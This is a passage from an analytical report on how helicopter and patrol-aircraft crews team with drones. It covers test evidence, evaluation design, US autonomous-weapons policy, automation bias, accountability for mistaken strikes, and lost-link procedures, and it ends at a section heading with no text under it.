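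The researchers asked another five pilots and seven drone instructors how a competent operator visibly demonstrates each skill. Both groups thought five of the skills were redundant or unimportant to teaming, including finding and tracking targets. For the other 20, they produced 140 indicators. One sign that an operator can keep aircraft clear of a missile is confirming when the path is clear. The researchers threw out answers such as "lack of confidence" because an observer could not measure them. Some of the indicators they kept, such as understanding the commander's intent, still need a good deal of interpretation.

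The institute later turned this work into rating scales. *Developing Performance Measures for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Skills* (Stewart, Bink and colleagues, 2015) presents 36 measures, each with descriptions of good, average and poor performance. Pilots and operators from a squadron that flew both OH-58Ds and Shadows rated 26 measures high in both validity and usefulness, and two low in both. "Validity" meant that experienced people thought a measure was relevant. The ratings did not show that teams with high scores later made fewer mistakes.

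### Preparing the first Apache crews

The 1-229th's pilots, who made the first Hellfire shot with a Gray Eagle in Afghanistan, were better prepared than most. Their 40 hours of classes covered how drones work, the levels of interoperability and basic tactics. In 18 hours of simulator training, they practised attacks using their own sight and attacks in which the drone marked the target. Specialists from the Apache programme taught the course with the battalion's own instructors, and the Army's evaluation directorate approved it.

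Steven Frazee, one of those instructors, thought the training lacked only practice with a real Gray Eagle. During a few days of working together on the ground and over a range, the pilots learned that the operators they would meet in Afghanistan described targets differently, which they could not have learned in a simulator.

Other units had the same problem. Mark Taylor, by then a training contractor for the Army, took part in interviews with aviation brigades returning from deployment. He reported in Aviation Digest that the brigades had not been organised to practise teaming at home and had lacked the opportunity. Much of their teaming overseas came from "dynamic re-taskings", in which a commander gives an aircraft a new job at short notice. His summary is not an official Army finding, but it fits what Davis said about the 1-229th's deployment.

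Taylor blamed the demand for drone video in two wars. Many new operators went to a war zone straight from their initial course, with little time to train with their unit. He wanted crews to first take classes together, then practice gunnery together, and then exercise with ground troops, so they would have met before a commander needed them.

Independent tests found similar weaknesses. DOT&E's *MQ-1C* reported that soldiers had not finished their training before the Gray Eagle's 2015 test in California. They improved during the test, but many remained weak at reconnaissance, mission planning and using their sensors. Tactics had not matured since the 2012 test, when DOT&E criticised the same gaps. DOT&E's 2018 *MQ-1C* judged that tactics had improved by the time soldiers tested the extended-range version that year.

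This progress is weak evidence of how well the drone's crews work with Apaches. The Army's project manager for drones told Breaking Defense (2015) that no Apaches took part in the 2015 test. The drone's crews worked instead with ground troops who had a portable video terminal. DOT&E's published summary of the 2018 test gives no result for teaming with Apaches either.

### The 2019 Apache test

The operational test of the Version 6 Apache provides the best independent evidence on the newer equipment. The Army had planned the test for 2018, but DOT&E reported that development testing that year found faults in several systems, including the one for teaming. The Army postponed the test to fix the faults, and DOT&E supported the delay.

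Soldiers tested the Version 6 Apache between April and June 2019. Army Technology reported that it flew with a drone and ground forces at West Fort Hood, Texas. Units with Version 6 and units with the older Version 4 flew realistic missions against an opposing force, so DOT&E could compare the two.

| Measure | Version 6 compared with Version 4 |
|---|---|
| Mission success | Higher scores |
| Range at which crews engaged targets | Longer |
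| Survivability | Better, partly because crews knew where enemy radars were |
| Workload | Lower, according to the pilots |
| Reliability, availability and maintenance | As good |
| Teaming with drones | Limited in both |

Version 6 was clearly the better helicopter, but drones probably contributed little to its advantage. The more likely reasons are its new camera and radar-locating sensor, and Link 16, which shortened the time crews needed to find enemy radars. A buyer who saw only the mission scores could easily credit teaming, which the Army advertised as one of Version 6's main improvements.

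Even when connected, crews worked with drones no better through MUMT-X than through the older MUMT-2, which only receives and relays video, so they may have gained little from MUMT-X's ability to control drones. DOT&E's public account leaves out how often crews connected and what they tried to do while connected.

DOT&E blamed immature procedures, the exacting coordination needed before each mission, the aircraft's interfaces, the operating concepts and the documentation. It recommended that the Army improve the connection between the aircraft, simplify the controls and displays, and write better training material. It did not estimate how much each fault contributed, which matters because a software update could simplify the controls but would not get an Apache battalion and a drone company to agree on procedures.

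Trials run by development teams have looked much better. Five years earlier, Hawkins reported a successful series of trials in which the AH-64E worked with the Gray Eagle and the Shadow at sites in Alabama and California. Such trials show that the equipment can work when specialists are on hand to set it up, whereas an operational test shows whether an ordinary unit can get it working while also flying a mission.

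It is unclear whether the Army has fixed the faults. Two searches found no later independent result for Apache teaming, although one may exist. DOT&E's May 2021 report to Congress on a test of the Shadow, which MUMT-X can also control, may contain more information.

The evidence the Army has published since is encouraging but weaker. The 2020 test that AIAA reported and the 2026 hangar test that Barnett described were demonstrations, not operational tests. The Army called teaming the "most revolutionary feature" of Version 6 in a release quoted in *U.S. Army AH-64E V6 Apaches Validated in Massive Counter-Drone Drill* (Satam, 2025). The quoted passage lists what the helicopter can do but gives no results.

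### The P-8 and Triton

Independent evidence on the P-8 and Triton as a pair is even scarcer. DOT&E's *MQ-4C* describes an assessment of Triton that ended in January 2016. Triton's crews detected and classified ships from farther away than the Navy required, but testers criticised the camera controls and the display for intercepted radar signals. The crews also sent video over the Common Data Link, but to a Navy laboratory rather than to a P-8. Triton used the same link with a P-8 in June 2016.

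Nearly ten years later, the Navy had still not started Triton's main operational test, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Navy had planned to begin it in January 2023. Since declaring the aircraft ready for service that summer, it had fielded five more versions without an operational test of how well any of them worked. DOT&E said the effect of these changes on Triton's imagery and tracking of ships was unknown.

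The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ-4C Triton* (DoD OIG, 2025) concluded that the Navy had put Triton into service despite known faults because it considered the aircraft useful to the fleet. Some of those faults were serious enough to prevent Triton from accomplishing its mission, but the public version blacks out how many. The audit recommended limiting when a programme can declare a system ready before this kind of test.

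Neither of DOT&E's two Triton reports gives a result for a P-8 and a Triton working together, though DOT&E's P-8 reports might. Even a good result would be hard to interpret at present. If nobody has measured which ships Triton misses on its own, a P-8 crew cannot know how much to rely on it when deciding which areas to leave unsearched.

### What an evaluator should ask

An evaluator should first measure how often the crew and drone connect, counting every mission on which the crew was supposed to have a drone, even if the drone never arrived. In the 2012 test, the Gray Eagle unit completed 223 of 307 attempted missions, or 73 percent. If an Apache's link had worked on 80 percent of those completed missions, the crew would have had a connected drone on 58 percent of all attempts. The evaluator should also record separately whether the crew received video and whether it could control the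 drone, because a crew can have one without the other.

Weather can also leave the team without its drone. The Gray Eagle's manual allowed it to fly for an hour in light rain, but the unit in the 2015 test did not fly it in any rain, fog or cloud. A team that trains only on clear days will not find out how often it will have to work without the drone.

Testers should time a handover from the first request until both crews have confirmed who has control, including any failed attempts. The slowest times matter as well as the average, because one very slow handover could lose the target. The number of steps is also an incomplete measure. By 2015 the Army had cut the procedure for controlling one Gray Eagle through another from 130 steps to 93, but an operator who makes a mistake on step 90 may still lose a lot of time.

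It is harder to test whether the team identifies targets correctly. In 2015, Gray Eagle crews found and reported enemy vehicles in 42 of the 48 mission segments that contained any. This is a good result, but it leaves out areas with no enemy, so a crew that reported every truck as hostile would have done well. A better test would include civilian vehicles and empty areas, and give a crew credit for correctly holding its fire. The evaluator could also ask the two crews separately what they think they are looking at before they discuss it.

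*Employing Manned and Autonomous Machines* (Cooley and Oswalt, 2024) proposes measuring how well people and machines work together as well as whether they complete the task. It suggests, for instance, that people show trust in a machine when they act quickly on its information without checking it. This measure can mislead, because an Apache gunner who takes ten seconds to check a drone's target with the helicopter's own sight would score lower on trust but may be doing what the commander wants.

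The evaluator also needs to know how the team responds to interference. DOT&E found the Gray Eagle vulnerable to electronic attack in 2015 and to cyberattack in 2018. A useful exercise would cut or degrade the link at an awkward moment, such as halfway through a handover. Observers could then time how long each crew takes to notice and ask both crews who they think is controlling the drone.

None of this shows whether a crew does better with a drone than without one. A test of that should have the same crews fly the same type of helicopter on similar missions, some with a drone and some without. Half the crews should start with the drone, so that practice does not favour either condition. The 2019 comparison could not isolate the drone's effect because it compared two versions of the Apache.

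The number of trials matters too. All six shared missile shots hit in the Gray Eagle's 2012 test, but a team that hits only 61 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of six hits in a row. It also matters which missions the evaluator counts, as in this invented example:

| Missions | Flown | Crew found the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone assigned, link worked | 12 | 10 | 83 percent |
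| Drone assigned, link failed | 8 | 3 | 38 percent |
| All missions with a drone assigned | 20 | 13 | 65 percent |
| No drone assigned | 20 | 12 | 60 percent |

Over all the missions, the drone's gain was one extra target in 20, which could easily be luck. Counting only the missions with a working link would exaggerate the benefit, making it seem that the drone raised the success rate from 60 to 83 percent. When the link failed, the crews did worse than crews who had never expected a drone, perhaps because they spent time trying to fix the link.

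## Deciding to use force

A team can find a target quickly, keep a clear picture of it and still attack the wrong people. Using force involves several decisions, which different people may make hours and thousands of miles apart.

### Five decisions

Someone has to decide what to look for, what an object is, whether the law allows an attack on it, whether to attack now, and whether to stop. The table shows who normally makes each decision and what software could take over. The Navy has not published the steps of a P-8 attack on a contact that Triton has found, so the entries for the sea are based on each crew's usual duties.

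| Decision | Apache and Gray Eagle | P-8 and Triton | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to look for | The commander sets the task, and the payload operator chooses where to point the camera | Fleet and intelligence staff set Triton's task, and a P-8 crew can ask for a change | Plan the search and pick out objects that match a description |
| What an object is | The payload operator suggests an answer, and the Apache crew confirms it | Triton's operators classify the ship, and the P-8 crew can fly over and check | Label the object and estimate how likely the label is to be right |
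| Whether the law allows an attack | The commander decides, and the Apache crew must refuse a plainly unlawful order | The commander decides, and the P-8 crew has the same duty to refuse | Check a list of protected sites and estimate the damage |
| Whether to attack now | The commander gives permission, and the Apache crew fires | The commander gives permission, and the P-8 crew fires | Choose the moment to fire |
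| Whether to stop | Either crew or the commander can call off the attack | The same people can, until launch, and afterwards only if the weapon still accepts orders | Break off if the scene changes or a time limit passes |

The truck in the Apache's 2014 test in Florida shows why the second and third decisions differ. When the man inside got out and began to set up a mortar, the legal position changed, but the vehicle was still a truck. On land, whether an attack is lawful often depends on what people are doing. At sea, an enemy warship is a military target by its nature, while a merchant ship usually is not unless it is helping the enemy's war effort. Classifying a ship correctly therefore settles more of the legal question than classifying a vehicle on land, and a mistake does more harm.

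The law also forbids commanders to attack a military target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software is badly suited to making that judgement. It can estimate how far fragments will travel, but a person has to decide how much the target matters militarily. A lawful attack may still be badly timed, for instance because a bystander is about to walk away or because the targeted truck might lead the crew to other fighters.

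Stopping is probably the safest of the five to automate. If software breaks off an attack by mistake, the team usually loses a target, which could be serious for troops under fire, but starting an attack by mistake may kill someone. A buyer could therefore reasonably accept much weaker evidence for an automatic stop than for an automatic start.

### The American rule

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on these decisions. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a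 force uses the weapon.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Class | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a target or a specific group of targets | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon does, and an operator can step in and stop it | Required, except for certain defensive uses |
| Autonomous without that supervision | The weapon does | Required, except for non-lethal effects such as jamming used against equipment |

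A weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator chooses what to attack, even if its software finds and identifies possible targets, alerts the operator, ranks the chosen targets and times the shot. The Pentagon could therefore automate most of the work of identifying objects, and part of the decision about when to attack, without a senior review.

The operator does not have to approve every shot either. They can approve a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, and let the weapon attack its members. All the tanks of a certain model would not count as a specific group. With an autonomous weapon, the human decision can come even earlier. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires human judgement, but this does not mean a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD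 Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, about the 2012 version, that this phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also says that the United States does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

When a weapon does need senior review, three officials must approve it before formal development, and three must do so again before units receive it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or seek the operator's input. Lawyers also review the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military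 need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent, and noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

The directive requires senior review for only some weapons, but every weapon it covers must go through realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and test again after later changes to check that safety features still work. The controls must also make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. That would help an Apache crew as much as the crew of a future drone, given the problems DOT&E found with the teaming displays.

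Some weapons have a setting for each class. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole attack by itself, but an operator makes the final decision, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. The directive requires senior review of any weapon with a mode intended to let it select targets, even if users normally leave that mode off. An evaluator therefore needs to know about every mode, including any not shown in a demonstration.

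The directive would cover autonomous functions that help the Gray Eagle attack, because that aircraft carries missiles. It excludes unarmed platforms such as Triton. The Navy could therefore give Triton software that labels ships without meeting the directive's testing rules, even if a P-8 crew later used one of those labels to choose a target. A cautious reviewer might treat Triton as part of the P-8's weapon system, but the text does not clearly require this. The case for extending the rules to such software is strong, because a false label has the same effect on the ship whichever aircraft it came from.

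### The version in force

The latest public version of the directive took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, until 3 September to issue it and required him to review the directive every year. By early December, no reliable report had appeared that the Pentagon had met the deadline, so the 2023 version is presumably still in force. The memorandum also required a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never become public.

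The order to update came after a dispute about limits on military AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

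A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do if the new version shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to use their judgement. Both changes are worth checking for when the update appears. A new definition could also matter a great deal, because reclassifying a weapon from "autonomous" to "semi-autonomous" would exempt it from the senior review without changing how it works.

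### Meaningful human control

Campaigners for a treaty use a different standard, "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. Human Rights Watch (2024) objected to weapons in which the machine determines where, when or against what to apply force. Most supporters of a treaty want to ban weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and to regulate the rest.

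In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and on those designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the types of target, on how long and over what area they could operate, and on their use where civilians are present. It also wanted people to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

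The best argument for this standard is that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon knows what kind of target it should attack, but may not know which vehicle it will choose or who will be standing beside it. The legal judgement about harm to civilians depends on those facts. Many campaigners also believe it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide that a person should die, however accurate the machine is.

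Defenders of the American standard can reply that the moment before firing is often a bad time for judgement. A crew under missile attack may have only seconds to decide, while the people who set the weapon's limits beforehand may have had weeks and legal advice. Requiring an operator to approve each shot could also fail to provide real control if the operator lacks the time or information to disagree. Defenders can also argue that the rule should be flexible because the right arrangement for a ship defending itself against missiles is unlikely to suit a drone searching a town.

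Campaigners can fairly reply that a rule that fits every case may not forbid anything, and that the Pentagon decides for itself what is appropriate. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) wrote that the revised directive seemed designed to make it easier to field such weapons. But "meaningful" has the same weakness. Just Security notes that neither phrase has an agreed definition, so a government could sign a treaty on meaningful control and keep most of its existing weapons.

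The two positions are closer than their slogans. Both the directive and the Red Cross call for limits on time and area, and for operators to be able to switch a system off. They disagree about whether such limits should bind governments by law, whether any autonomous weapon may attack people, and whether a decision made in advance about a kind of situation can replace one about the actual target. Deciding in advance seems more reasonable where little can change after launch, such as in an attack on a warship in empty water, than in a town where people come and go.

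An Apache crew that chooses each target from a Gray Eagle's video would probably satisfy both standards on paper, but whether it does in practice depends on how well the crew can check what the video shows.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts certain weapons. In August 2026, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross called for a binding agreement, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). On 5 September, an expert group finished three years of work with a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the group's report "significantly watered down"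 but said a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

When the member states met in November to decide what to do next, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control or accountability. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Because the convention works by consensus, any one of the three could have blocked a deal.

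On 21 November, the states agreed to start developing rules over the next two years but left open whether those rules would be binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could take a more pessimistic view. Campaigners thought the delay would let the technology get further ahead of the negotiations, and some observers suggested moving the talks to a forum where one country cannot block an agreement.

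The agreement puts no new limits on how an Apache or P-8 crew works with a drone. A binding treaty might not either, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Such a treaty would probably not cover software that labels a ship and leaves the attack to a crew, just as the Pentagon's directive does not cover Triton. But if the crew always accepts the label, the software is in effect selecting the target.

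### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator and respond to certain events. Half the students also had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was usually but not always right.

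When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same events without an aid. The aid also sometimes recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, and students followed it in about two-thirds of cases. Students with the aid had therefore stopped looking for events it missed and checking what it told them. Students in a laboratory had little to lose, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a military crew would err.

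Having a second person check may not reduce errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs followed bad advice and missed things as often as people working alone. Warning participants about the bias in training reduced the first kind of mistake but not the second. The result for pairs is a problem for any team that measures safety by the number of people who approved a target.

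The best-known military case involves the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can identify incoming missiles and fire at them with little human help. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British inquiry found that the computer had classified the jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The jet's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked its usual communications with headquarters. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

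Automation bias cannot account for the whole accident, because several things went wrong at once. But the inquiry also noted that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. It thought the computer might have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. A human was in the loop, and the crew followed its rules for self-defence, but both the crew and the rules relied on the computer's label.

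On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had wrongly reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer told the unit to make its launchers ready without meaning to order an attack. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. It seems that nobody decided to attack at that moment, whereas a person had decided to attack the Tornado because of a false label.

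The Patriot's targets were also rare. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles in a campaign in which allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a small chance of mistaking an aircraft for a missile could get someone killed. Under the current directive, an operator-supervised system that defends a base against such missiles would still need testing but would be exempt from senior review.

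### Labels instead of pictures

A P-8 crew could face a similar problem if Triton's software sends it labelled contacts instead of images. Suppose ten of the 1,000 ships in an area are enemy warships. The software recognises nine of them and wrongly labels 2 percent of the other ships as warships.

| | Ships | Labelled "enemy warship" |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy warships | 10 | 9 |
| Other ships | 990 | About 20 |
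| Total | 1,000 | About 29 |

About two-thirds of the ships with this label would be harmless, even though the software labels 98 percent of harmless ships correctly. A crew that heard only "98 percent accurate" might trust each label far too much. The crew needs to know how often this label is right in this stretch of sea, a rate that will change with the number of warships there.

Some false labels would be harder to catch than others. A crew should notice on the first camera pass if the software has labeled a container ship as a destroyer. From 20 miles away, though, the crew may struggle to tell a naval supply ship from a similar merchant ship. The software is also most likely to be wrong in cases like this, when the crew would be least able to catch the mistake.

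An Apache crew currently has some protection against mistakes because it sees the Gray Eagle's video. But if the drone's software drew a red box around a man and labelled him "armed", the payload operator, the copilot gunner and the commander would all see the label before forming a view. They already share a camera, and sharing a label would make their opinions even less independent. To reduce this effect, one of them could look at the plain video first, though this would take a few extra seconds. The software could also show the label beside a recent image and include the next most likely answer, such as "rifle, or possibly a shovel", to prompt another look.

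Telling crews to be careful is unlikely to be enough. Testers could put a few false software labels into exercises and record how often the crew rejects them. They should also include correct labels, because a crew that rejects everything would score perfectly on the false ones. If the crew accepts nearly all the false labels, a commander should assume that the software is in effect identifying the objects, even if the procedure requires human approval.

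### Who answers for a mistake

Responsibility for a remote attack can be spread across a team, in which one person may find the target, another approve the attack and a third fire. On 21 February 2010, for example, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province while analysts in Florida studied the video. A ground commander approved an attack, and Kiowa Warrior helicopters fired. The vehicles were carrying civilians, and the attack killed at least 15 of them.

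Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the Army, found that the Predator's crew had ignored or played down signs that the people were not fighters. He also blamed command posts for failing to analyse information they already had and pass it to the ground commander. The helicopter crews had joined last and relied on what the others told them, but they got the first close look. They stopped firing after they saw brightly coloured clothing and suspected that women were present. The top American commander in Afghanistan disciplined six officers there and asked the Air Force to investigate the drone's crew.

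That investigation could trace the mistake through people who had spoken and typed messages to each other, but labels produced by software would make the mistake harder to trace. Suppose Triton's software mistakes a merchant ship for a warship, an operator passes on the label, a commander approves an attack and a P-8 crew fires. The law generally judges people on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so the operator, commander and crew might all have acted reasonably. The original error may lie with engineers who trained the software on too few merchant ships, or with officials who accepted the software without enough testing.

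Campaigners call this an accountability gap and cite it as a reason to ban some weapons. The United States replies that the chain of command already makes people responsible. Under the directive, those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and commanders must use it as its designers and testers intended. These duties do not settle how to divide the blame when everyone relied on the same false label. NSPM-11 also holds commanders accountable, though in a passage about civil liberties and privacy. Just Security describes a swarm pursuing tanks that have scattered since a commander approved the group as a target, and it is unclear whether that commander would be held responsible for an unlawful attack.

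Investigators may also blame whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), comparing the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame even if they had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation and its builders. A copilot gunner who fires at a mislabelled truck could easily be blamed this way, because pulling the trigger is the most visible act in the sequence.

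There is still a case for holding operators responsible, because Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in another experiment, published in 2000, that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. But accountability can improve a decision only if the person has a way to check the machine and enough time to do it. A gunner with the helicopter's own sight and a minute to spare can check, but a P-8 crew that receives only a label and a position can't unless it flies closer.

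A commander can reduce the confusion by telling each person before the mission which of the five decisions are theirs. The team should also record the label, the image and what each person saw when they agreed to the attack. The Navy has had trouble extracting this kind of data from Triton. If investigators could not recover the label that a P-8 crew had received, they could much more easily blame the crew than the software.

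## Planning for a lost link or a lost aircraft

A commander can call off a drone's attack only while someone can communicate with the drone. If its connection to its controller fails or an enemy jams it, which is called lost link, the drone has to follow the instructions it already has. The team chooses those instructions before take-off and should update them during the flight, because nobody can change them once the link is lost.

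A link can fail in one direction and still work in the other, so losing a drone's signals doesn't prove that it has started its lost-link plan. U.S. Air Force investigators described a 2016 case in which a Predator's crew stopped receiving the drone's signals and assumed that it was flying its emergency route. The drone was still receiving their commands, including a throttle setting of idle, and it descended until it hit the ground.

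### Five possible instructions

Designers can program a drone to take one action or a sequence of actions when its link fails. The table compares the risks of each option.

| Instruction | Risk in an unarmed search | Further risk on an armed mission |
|---|---|---|
| Hold (circle in one place) | The drone uses up fuel, and an enemy has longer to find it | Its missiles could end up in enemy hands if it comes down there |
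| Return to base | The team loses its view of the target | Troops lose the drone's missiles when they may need them |
| Land at once | An enemy may capture the sensors | An enemy may capture the missiles too |
| Continue | The drone may search the wrong place or enter closed airspace | It may attack after the situation has changed, with nobody able to stop it |
| End the mission | The team gives up a search that the drone could have finished safely | The drone breaks off an attack that troops were relying on |

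A drone instructed to end its mission still has to go somewhere, so designers combine that instruction with one to hold, return or land.

Suppose a Gray Eagle is following a truck, and an Apache is ten minutes away when the link fails. At 30 miles per hour, the truck could be five miles away by the time the helicopter arrives. If the drone is programmed to circle where it lost the link, it may be over an empty road by then, and if it flies back to base, nothing is left overhead. If its software can keep following the truck, the crew could get the picture back as soon as the link recovers. Following the truck puts few people at risk as long as the drone stays in approved airspace. Letting the drone attack while the link is down would be much harder to justify, since the truck might have stopped to pick up a family.

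### What authority survives

A commander can exercise much of their authority through instructions given in advance. They can limit the area, set a time when permission expires, name the object the drone may follow and forbid it to use weapons. These limits still apply when nobody can communicate with the drone, but they cannot replace human judgement when something happens that the commander did not foresee.

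The effect of a lost link depends on the kind of human control. A drone with a human in the loop needs approval to fire, so it cannot fire without a link. A drone with a human on the loop can fire unless its supervisor vetoes the attack, and after the link is lost the supervisor can no longer do so. Its permission to fire should therefore end when the link does, unless a commander has knowingly accepted an attack that nobody can call off.

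In a remote engagement, the link can also fail while the missile is in flight. If that had happened during the Hellfire's 19-second flight in May 2014, the Gray Eagle's operator could not have corrected the laser's aim or moved it away from a passer-by. Before agreeing to the shot, crews need to know what the laser would do if the link failed.

### When the drone does the wrong thing

A drone may fail to follow its lost-link plan. In August 2017 a Predator flying from Incirlik in Turkey lost its satellite link and crashed. Investigators found that it had not attempted its pre-programmed emergency mission (Air Force Times, 2019).

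A drone can also follow its lost-link plan when the plan does not suit the situation. The U.S. Air Force's Air Combat Command described one such accident in Kuwait in September 2020. A Reaper had just landed and was rolling along the runway when another crew tried to launch a different Reaper on the same radio frequency. The first drone lost its link and began to turn left. Its built-in procedure then called for full power and a take-off, so it ran off the runway and suffered catastrophic damage. Climbing away would make sense for a drone that lost its link just before touching down, but this one had already landed.

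Testers should therefore cut the link during take-off, landing and a change of controller as well as in level flight. They should also check whether the drone does what its crew expects, because other aircraft will rely on the crew's prediction of where it is going.

### What a Gray Eagle does

Colonel Nicholas Ryan, who works on the Army's plans for future drones, told the defence news site DefenseScoop in December 2025 that when the Gray Eagle loses its operator, it automatically ends its mission and goes back to its station (*The Army is hoping for a big new drone by 2028*). This is the most cautious arrangement in the table for an attack, because the drone stops work and flies towards people who may be able to regain control.

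After losing its link, the drone still has to land, normally on a command from its ground crew, and published accident entries suggest that this can be the hard part. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident General Atomics MQ-1C Gray Eagle, Monday 29 May 2017* (2018) records a drone that lost its link about 3,000 feet above the ground in Kuwait while descending to land. The crew could not establish a direct radio link, and the drone ran out of fuel and came down. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 210889* (2018) lists another Gray Eagle that crashed in Afghanistan in 2013 after losing its link while descending to a runway.

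A third entry fits Ryan's description less well. In Aviation Safety Network's *Incident General Atomics MQ-1C Gray Eagle, Saturday 4 March 2017*, a drone in Afghanistan reportedly stayed in its orbit after the link failed. Its crew may have already set it to hold, or the Army may have changed the procedure since. Users write these entries and nobody guarantees their accuracy, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

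An Apache complicates the plan because it has its own link to the drone. The helicopter's crew might still have control when the ground station has lost it, which was one of Milstead's reasons for letting Apache crews take over. Ryan did not discuss whether a helicopter's link would keep the drone on its mission. The two crews should find out beforehand, or the Apache crew may plan an attack around a drone that is already flying back to base.

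If an enemy shoots down an Apache whose crew is directing a Gray Eagle, the ground operators have to take back control of the drone at once, and they may want to use it to search for the helicopter's crew. They can do this only if their own link to the drone works and they know that the Apache had control.

### The demand to carry on

Ryan said the Gray Eagle's successor, which the Army hopes to give to a first unit by fiscal 2028, must continue its mission when an enemy jams or cuts its signal. "We can't afford that in the future," he said of the Gray Eagle's present behaviour. He cited the war between Russia and Ukraine, where constant signal disruption and air defences both threaten drones.

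His argument is strong for reconnaissance. If a drone goes home whenever it loses its signal, an enemy can protect a whole area just by jamming signals there. Troops would also lose the drone's help against a capable enemy, when they needed it most. A drone that carried on could finish photographing a road and send its pictures after leaving the jammed area.

If a drone carried on with an attack after losing its link, the enemy's jamming would no longer protect the target, but it would cut off the people who might stop the attack. A commander who learned that the vehicle was an ambulance, for example, could not withdraw permission. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan stopped firing because of the clothing they saw. A drone attacking without a link would need software that could recognize such clothing and treat it as an equally strong reason to stop.

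Armies already fire missiles and shells they cannot recall, which is a fair argument for letting a drone continue an attack after losing its link if the target is fixed and a commander has just approved the strike. The argument is weaker for a drone that can fly for a day, because the facts behind an approval may be hours old by the time it fires. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that cannot keep to its limits should stop or ask its operator, and because a jammed drone cannot reach its operator, its only option is to stop.

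Ryan said the new drone must be able to work in such areas "without requiring a human to be in the loop". That could mean flying and searching on its own, or it could include choosing targets and firing. The Army could get much of the military benefit by letting the drone navigate, search and record without a link while keeping its missiles locked. If it also wants the drone to fire without a link, it should specify which attacks may go ahead, how recently a person must have approved them and what would make the drone break off.

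### The Reaper losses

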